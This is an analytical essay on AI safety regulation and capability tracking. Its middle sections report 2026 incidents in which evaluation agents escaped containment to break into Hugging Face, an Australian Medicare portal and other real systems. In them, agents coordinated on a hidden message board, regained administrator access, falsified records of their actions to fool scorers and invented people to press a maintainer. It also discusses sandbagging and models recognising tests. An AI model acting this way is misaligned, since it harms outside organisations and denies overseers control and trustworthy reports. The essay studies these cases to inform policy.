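Safety regulation usually improves after accidents, as when regulators change procedures after an air crash investigation. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) discusses the possibility that some AI failures are too serious to allow a second chance. It presents *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report that the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group launched in Geneva in July. The report identifies four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. It calls for a Global Compact limited to such risks, with shared definitions, an international exchange of incident reports, and a "two-key" system in which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from independent overseers as well as their developers.

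Strategic Foresight Group also wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers and governments would have to show that dangerous processes die out faster than they spread. Nobody would have to estimate the true probability of catastrophe. Its precedent is the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton asked whether the first atomic explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that the risk was vanishingly small.

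In the worked example, this is a claim that L is enormous. If L were 1,000K, binding now would be the better choice at any p above 0.2%. But the Manhattan Project is of limited help as a precedent, because its physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate the danger, and they went ahead once they judged it tiny. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so requiring that kind of proof from developers today would work as a ban. People can also imagine an enormous L for almost any new technology, so the size of the imagined loss can't settle the matter without some evidence about p.

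The group's less ambitious proposal is easier to defend. It relies on the power that countries importing AI have over developers that want to sell there. These countries can demand risk assessments, certificates or insurance. The government of a large market could therefore adopt binding rules without a treaty and revise them without asking every other government.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said "Don't wait for Chernobyl" in Singapore in May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. He expects that after a disaster on that scale the public would demand a shutdown of AI, which would waste the trillions of dollars that companies are investing. If he is right, companies that oppose early rules are risking much harsher ones. The nuclear record partly supports him. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum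 in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, but France kept its reactors and went on building more.

### Waiting for evidence, or requiring it

Several opponents of early rules say they would accept regulation once the evidence supported it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new regulatory regime until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. That year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

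Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of it and often have reason to keep it private. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat began deceiving and threatening some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue them. A government that waits for more evidence may therefore wait a long time.

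There is also more evidence about dangers that have already happened than about new ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before its tenth launch. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They criticise the 2024 article because five of its authors had undisclosed links to technology companies. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

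The comparison with tobacco has limits. When a doctor urged Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence about smoking, the US Surgeon General had already reported that it caused lung cancer. The industry was disputing existing evidence. For the worst AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and some people who ask for it are sincere. Some alarms, such as the one over encryption, have also been mistaken.

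Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, much as food labelling rules require manufacturers to list ingredients without banning any. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules early, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

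Critics may object that process rules are burdensome and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the information later persuades legislators to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. Their answer about the burden is less convincing for small developers, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff to write reports.

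The two camps agree on more than this dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although they fault it for not saying what regulators should do about them. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, again including Narayanan, argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. The camps still disagree, largely over how much governments should compel.

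In the worked example, a process rule is tracking that developers cannot refuse. It costs c, far less than K, and reduces q. Voluntary tracking may reduce q less, because companies can choose what to reveal. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary transparency can mislead if companies disclose only what reflects well on them. A voluntary scheme could still be worth having while legislators debate binding rules, but its organisers shouldn't assume that it finds dangers as reliably as a legal duty would.

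### What if the numbers are guesses?

Sceptics reply that p and L are guesses because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to work from. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that staff at the US Food and Drug Administration usually know which harms to look for before they approve a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability from trials. Frontier AI involves Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign reliable probabilities and may not know all the possible outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that this kind of approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it without changes, though they expect better tests and experience with other rules to help.

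The sceptics are right that a government can't use the example to decide what to do. With p at 10%, binding now is slightly cheaper than waiting, but with p at 0.1% it costs about a hundred times as much, and forecasters' estimates of p can differ that widely. But waiting also depends on guesses that nobody has past data to support. Given the other numbers in the example, someone who prefers waiting without tracking must think that p is below 9.5% or that L is less than nine times the cost of the rule.

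Cheap measures depend much less on the guesses. Suppose a reporting rule costs a fiftieth of K and cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1. With L still at 20K, waiting with the rule is better than waiting without it if p exceeds about 0.3%. Someone who puts p at 0.1% would still reject the rule as protection against catastrophe, although reports of ordinary fraud and hacking alone might be worth the cost.

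## Which failure modes of frontier AI are understood by now?

Some people would delay binding rules until researchers understand how frontier AI fails. The incidents of 2026 allow at least a partial check on whether that condition has been met, but the answer depends on what "understand" means. It can mean that someone has observed a failure, that testers can reproduce it and say how often it happens under given conditions, that researchers can explain it well enough to predict which systems will fail, or that developers can reliably prevent it even as models and their uses change.

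These four levels don't always come in that order. The British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C. Lawmakers can likewise require a safeguard that works even if no one has yet explained the failure it prevents.

### Agents acting outside their authorised scope

Four cases of this failure became public between July and September 2026. The largest began at OpenAI, which had turned off some safeguards to measure how well two models could break into computers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more persistent model meant only for internal research. On 8 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents running on these models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, private code and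 some private data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company redact non-public information.

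Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

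That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models in six of those runs had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, malicious code ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the test machines had internet access although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic found the cases on 23 and 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

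Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that people set up the tests wrongly and the models had no aims of their own. This is only partly convincing, because in all four of its runs Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as a real system and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation on seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer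 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it admits it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved.

In the fourth case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending, a task unrelated to testing hacking skill. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

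Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. They emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. The government is also asking why its own systems failed to detect the break-in.

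| Incident | Began | Who discovered it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, after which OpenAI traced it to its agents | 5 days for the breach, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Three organisations | April | Anthropic | At least three months |
| Public software project and others | 25 July | AISI | Less than six weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | About 14 weeks |

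Researchers had predicted this kind of failure in general terms. OpenAI says it has spent a decade studying "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. AISI says deception in pursuit of a task was largely theoretical until recently, so theorists had at least considered it. Both organisations were surprised by how far the agents went.

No test designed to find such behaviour caught any of the four cases. They happened during evaluations of something else, and the organisations learned of them from security alerts, a victim's announcement or a later search of the records. In AISI's case, the agents were acting on the live internet and three days passed before anyone noticed, although AISI presents the case as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled setting.

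### How good is the explanation?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. No model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. When OpenAI reviewed the models' training, it also found cases in which a model had earned a reward by cheating or by tampering with its surroundings, and such tampering became more common during one training run.

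This account is plausible, but OpenAI wrote it about itself, and METR disagrees with part of it. OpenAI says the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would make solutions harder to steal but do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

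METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's own work at OpenAI covered neither question.

Errors in AISI's instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also exceeded their authority in runs where they had everything they needed. How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, where the internet was open and the task was hard. Anthropic's records, which cover several models and count only actual break-ins, show 6 in 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including even one break-in.

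OpenAI reports that the instructions and software used in its public products can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but the experiments are preliminary. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Even a few can be enough, since METR found that a single agent started the main message board and that others copied what individual agents discovered.

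Testers can therefore reproduce this failure and partly explain it, but nobody has shown they can reliably prevent it. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk was no longer hypothetical, but that those disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. The evidence for a pattern is stronger now, but models from the same two companies caused all four cases.

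### Deception in tests and loss of control

Deception in tests has reached about the same level. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. METR cautions that it may have missed some because it had to rely on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In the cases it found, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. AISI saw behavior closer to the usual fear of agents deceiving people. Its agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people publicly challenged the agent's code.

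The two accounts of the OpenAI incident are again hard to reconcile. OpenAI says the attempts it observed to falsify actions did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR says it found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different records, but a regulator would need to know which account is right before relying on such logs.

Anthropic's cases also show that a model can mistake the real world for a test, whereas testers usually worry that it will recognise a test and behave well only there. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrote that its plan would be unacceptable if so, and then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed that real people were part of an exercise. If models can mistake reality for a test or a test for reality, both good and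 bad behaviour in a test are weak evidence of how they will behave outside it.

Nobody has observed a full loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, but the July incident contained some of its parts. Agents worked for days without their developer's knowledge, and on 19 July agents from another internal model regained administrator access to an OpenAI system using material left over from the earlier activity. OpenAI's staff began shutting the agents out the next day, and by 29 July they had shut down all the models in the family they held responsible. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. METR did not examine the most important question here, whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances.

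### Misuse by people

Researchers understand misuse in cyberattacks better because its cause is clear. A model that finds security flaws can find them for an attacker as well as a defender. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Testers can also measure the skill involved. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a version of Mythos became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Developers block many dangerous requests in their public products, but OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents before long.

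It is less clear how well biological misuse is understood. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and co-authors estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

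The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and it shows that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into laboratory skill. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable and can act as agents. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists or chemical weapons.

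Insisting on observed cases of this failure mode would be a mistake, because it would mean waiting for an attack. Further trials with current models could supply much of the missing knowledge.

### Enough for which rules?

| Failure mode | Observed | Reproduced under test | Explained | Reliably prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, as a skill | Largely | No |
| Biological and chemical misuse | No well-documented attack | One trial, on older models | Partly | Unknown |
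| Agents outside their authorised scope | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Deception in tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Loss of control | Only parts of it, briefly | Only parts of it | No | Unknown |

One reading of this evidence is that governments already know enough to write rules on containment, access and incident reporting. In all four incidents, the agents lacked the safeguards in customers' versions and could reach outside systems, and nobody stopped them in time. A law could require developers to monitor such runs in real time, stop them when an alert shows that agents have exceeded their limits, and tell affected parties within days. The duty to stop might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since there was an alert on 27 June. With a notification deadline, Australia, whose government now plans AI safety legislation, would have been told in August. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI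 have all since announced tighter network controls and closer monitoring, so they evidently think such measures are feasible.

The surprises may instead show how little anyone knows. Three expert organisations with full access to their own test systems failed to foresee what agents would do there, and legislators would hardly have done better. A rule written in early June to contain hacking tests would not have covered the Medicare breach, because that agent was doing research on public spending. AISI's policy on internet access was reasonable for earlier models but became dangerous within a few generations, and the same could happen to a detailed statute.

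The second reading is persuasive against rules that prescribe particular technical controls, and against any pass mark that declares a model safe, since that would require knowing how to prevent failures, which nobody does. Like the earlier arguments for waiting, it is a weak argument against a duty to report. It has some force against containment rules, but enough is known from the incidents about the conditions in which failures occur to justify a general duty to confine and monitor agents that run without safeguards, with the details left to standards that can change quickly.

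People who argue for waiting before adopting binding rules don't have to say how much understanding would be enough. If they don't, they can cite any new incident as proof that AI is still poorly understood, while their opponents cite it as proof that the rules are due. Edesess leaves the question to accumulating experience. Casado comes closer to a test by asking that people first understand AI's marginal risk.

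The Medicare breach did comparatively little damage. Cyprus Mail lists much larger breaches in Australia, including one in 2022 that exposed the data of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank. The Medicare breach was new in that nobody intended it and that the company responsible may have taken almost eight weeks to notice it. Anyone who applies Casado's test has to decide whether that is a new risk or an old one with a new cause.

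## How can capabilities be tracked before there are rules?

In the incidents of 2026, people mostly learned what the agents would do only after the agents had done it. Capability tracking is meant to reveal sooner what AI systems can do. Someone has to choose tasks, get access to models, run and score trials, turn the scores into a scale, publish the results, and tie some level on the scale to a decision. None of this requires a law, although a developer can refuse to cooperate at several points.

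METR, a nonprofit, runs the best-known tracker. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

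METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them doing the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time. The professionals start without any background knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. People who know the project can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the staff who maintained it.

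METR can test a released model much as any customer would, but it needs the developer's help to test it more thoroughly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

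The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. They adjust this set-up on a small group of tasks, then run each task in the main set six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI tools and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every model. In August 2026, its tracker still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models that had broken into real companies' systems.

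### Turning successes into hours

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the time t that a person needs for the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. P falls in an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of t increases. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

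The same equation gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

Which success rate matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again does not need the reliability that a company needs to replace a programmer. It was therefore already alarming when Mythos completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in only 3 of 10 attempts.

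A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows how much the horizon has changed. The first four rows come from METR (2026) and predate a correction in March that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

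| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

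Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. On METR's larger set of tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. The new tasks also exposed a weakness in designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable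 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Scales without hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many existing benchmarks. It uses models' scores to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it doesn't need data on how long people take to complete the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this breadth makes the index harder to interpret. Readers can use it to tell that one model is ahead of another, but not what either could do to a hospital's network, for example.

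AISI grades hacking tasks by the expertise a person would need, from apprentice to expert, and also tests whether a model can attack a simulated network from start to finish. These tests measure something closer to an actual danger than either of the general scales does, and would make a better basis for a rule about cyberattacks. They don't help with biology or with agents that exceed their authority.

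### What the faults do to a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches 40 hours. No developer is known to use this exact rule, but the example shows how much the faults in the measurement matter.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

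It isn't obvious how to score a model that cheats on a test. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its skill. And if the danger is hacking, finding a hole in the test environment is part of the skill being tested. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify how testers will score cheating, and the right rule may vary with the risk.

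There are too few long tasks to measure the top of the scale reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used for Mythos take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up online (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. The 40-hour threshold would be beyond the range this suite can reliably measure, so a developer could pass it without anyone being able to show that it had.

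Changing the tasks or the test software can also move an unchanged model across a threshold. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so it would have crossed a three-hour threshold on the new tasks but not on the old ones. When METR switched to testing software developed by AISI, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, though random variation probably explains some of this. Results on the new tasks were nearly the same with either software. Unless the test version is specified in advance along with the threshold, a developer free to choose the test could pick a version that gives a lower score.

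Equal increases in the length of tasks AI can do don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A trivial improvement could take a model past a threshold set at 15 minutes. This matters less for future thresholds, which would be set in hours or days.

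### When a model knows it is in a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The concern applies to recent models too, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

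A model can distort its capability score by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It would then appear to be below a threshold it had already passed, and underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. Recognising a test doesn't by itself distort the score, because the model may still try its hardest.

Testers can sometimes counter sandbagging if they can retrain the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the skill back without the password. But the researchers had built in the hiding themselves, and a model that learned to hide a skill on its own might be harder to correct. Outside testers also can't retrain a closed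 model unless its developer lets them.

### Test tasks and real work

Critics of METR's chart object that even an accurate horizon would be misleading. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, and none involve working with other agents. METR acknowledges much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

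Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time-horizon chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon (the length of task at which agents succeed half the time) of a few hours at most, whereas METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos on its own tasks.

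The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because they measure task length for different people. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to its own researchers, who know the code, while METR times people new to it. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times longer, as in METR's small experiment, a task that takes two to four hours at OpenAI would take a newcomer between 10 and 72 hours. This can't explain the whole discrepancy, since Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. A threshold such as "a 40-hour task" therefore means little unless it specifies who would be doing the task.

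The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

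Tracking therefore shows AI's rate of improvement more accurately than its current level of capability, but thresholds are based on the level. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level means that AI reaches the threshold about five months earlier or later than the chart shows.

### From a reading to a decision

A threshold has no effect until somebody promises to act on it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we must have safeguards Y in place". For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get it to do so, and would delay the model if the safeguards weren't ready.

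Such a promise is attractive because people can agree on it even when they disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon expects the promise to require little of them. Someone who expects AI to do so next year gets the safeguards written down beforehand, which removes some of the delay that made waiting so damaging in the worked example.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, defined as full automation of AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

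This definition includes no horizon in hours, so someone has to judge what the measurements imply. A rough measurement is enough while models are far below a threshold. In late 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and concluded that the model was a low-risk step, because automating AI research would require a far longer horizon. By June 2026, the horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to use this way. METR still judged that Sol fell short of the Critical level, at which OpenAI would have to stop, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

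METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on closer access and produced a result that outsiders can hardly check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's help. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up, well above this estimate, although the companies and measures differ. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal which findings depended on the missing material. A regulator with inspection powers could at least have read the evidence in confidence.

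A warning threshold must also be low enough to leave time to act. If safeguards take six months to build and horizons double every four months, the horizon will grow 2.8-fold before the safeguards are ready. The warning level should then be about a third of the dangerous level. If the measured horizon may also be 2.3 times too low, the warning level should be about 15% of the dangerous level. Developers will find this margin expensive, because they may build safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. But if they set the warning at the dangerous level, the safeguards will not be ready in time.

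OpenAI now says the law should require AI companies to track and report signs of self-improvement. This would make a voluntary measurement mandatory, through a kind of process rule that several opponents of early regulation already accept.

### Official trackers and proposed observatories

Governments and international bodies have begun tracking AI too, and others have proposed new bodies for the purpose.

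The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI against human abilities. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI in August 2025. The international network of AI safety institutes brings together government testers from countries including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It was founded in 2024 and has since been renamed to emphasise measurement.

In 2023, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and others proposed a Global AI Observatory, modeled partly on the UN's climate science panel. In 2025, an expert group reporting to the Council of Presidents, an association of former UN General Assembly presidents, proposed a Global AGI Observatory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

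| Tracker | What it measures | Access to models | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD capability indicators | Nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics, on five levels | None of its own; experts judge published evidence | First ratings in June 2025, mostly level 2 or 3 for systems of late 2024 |
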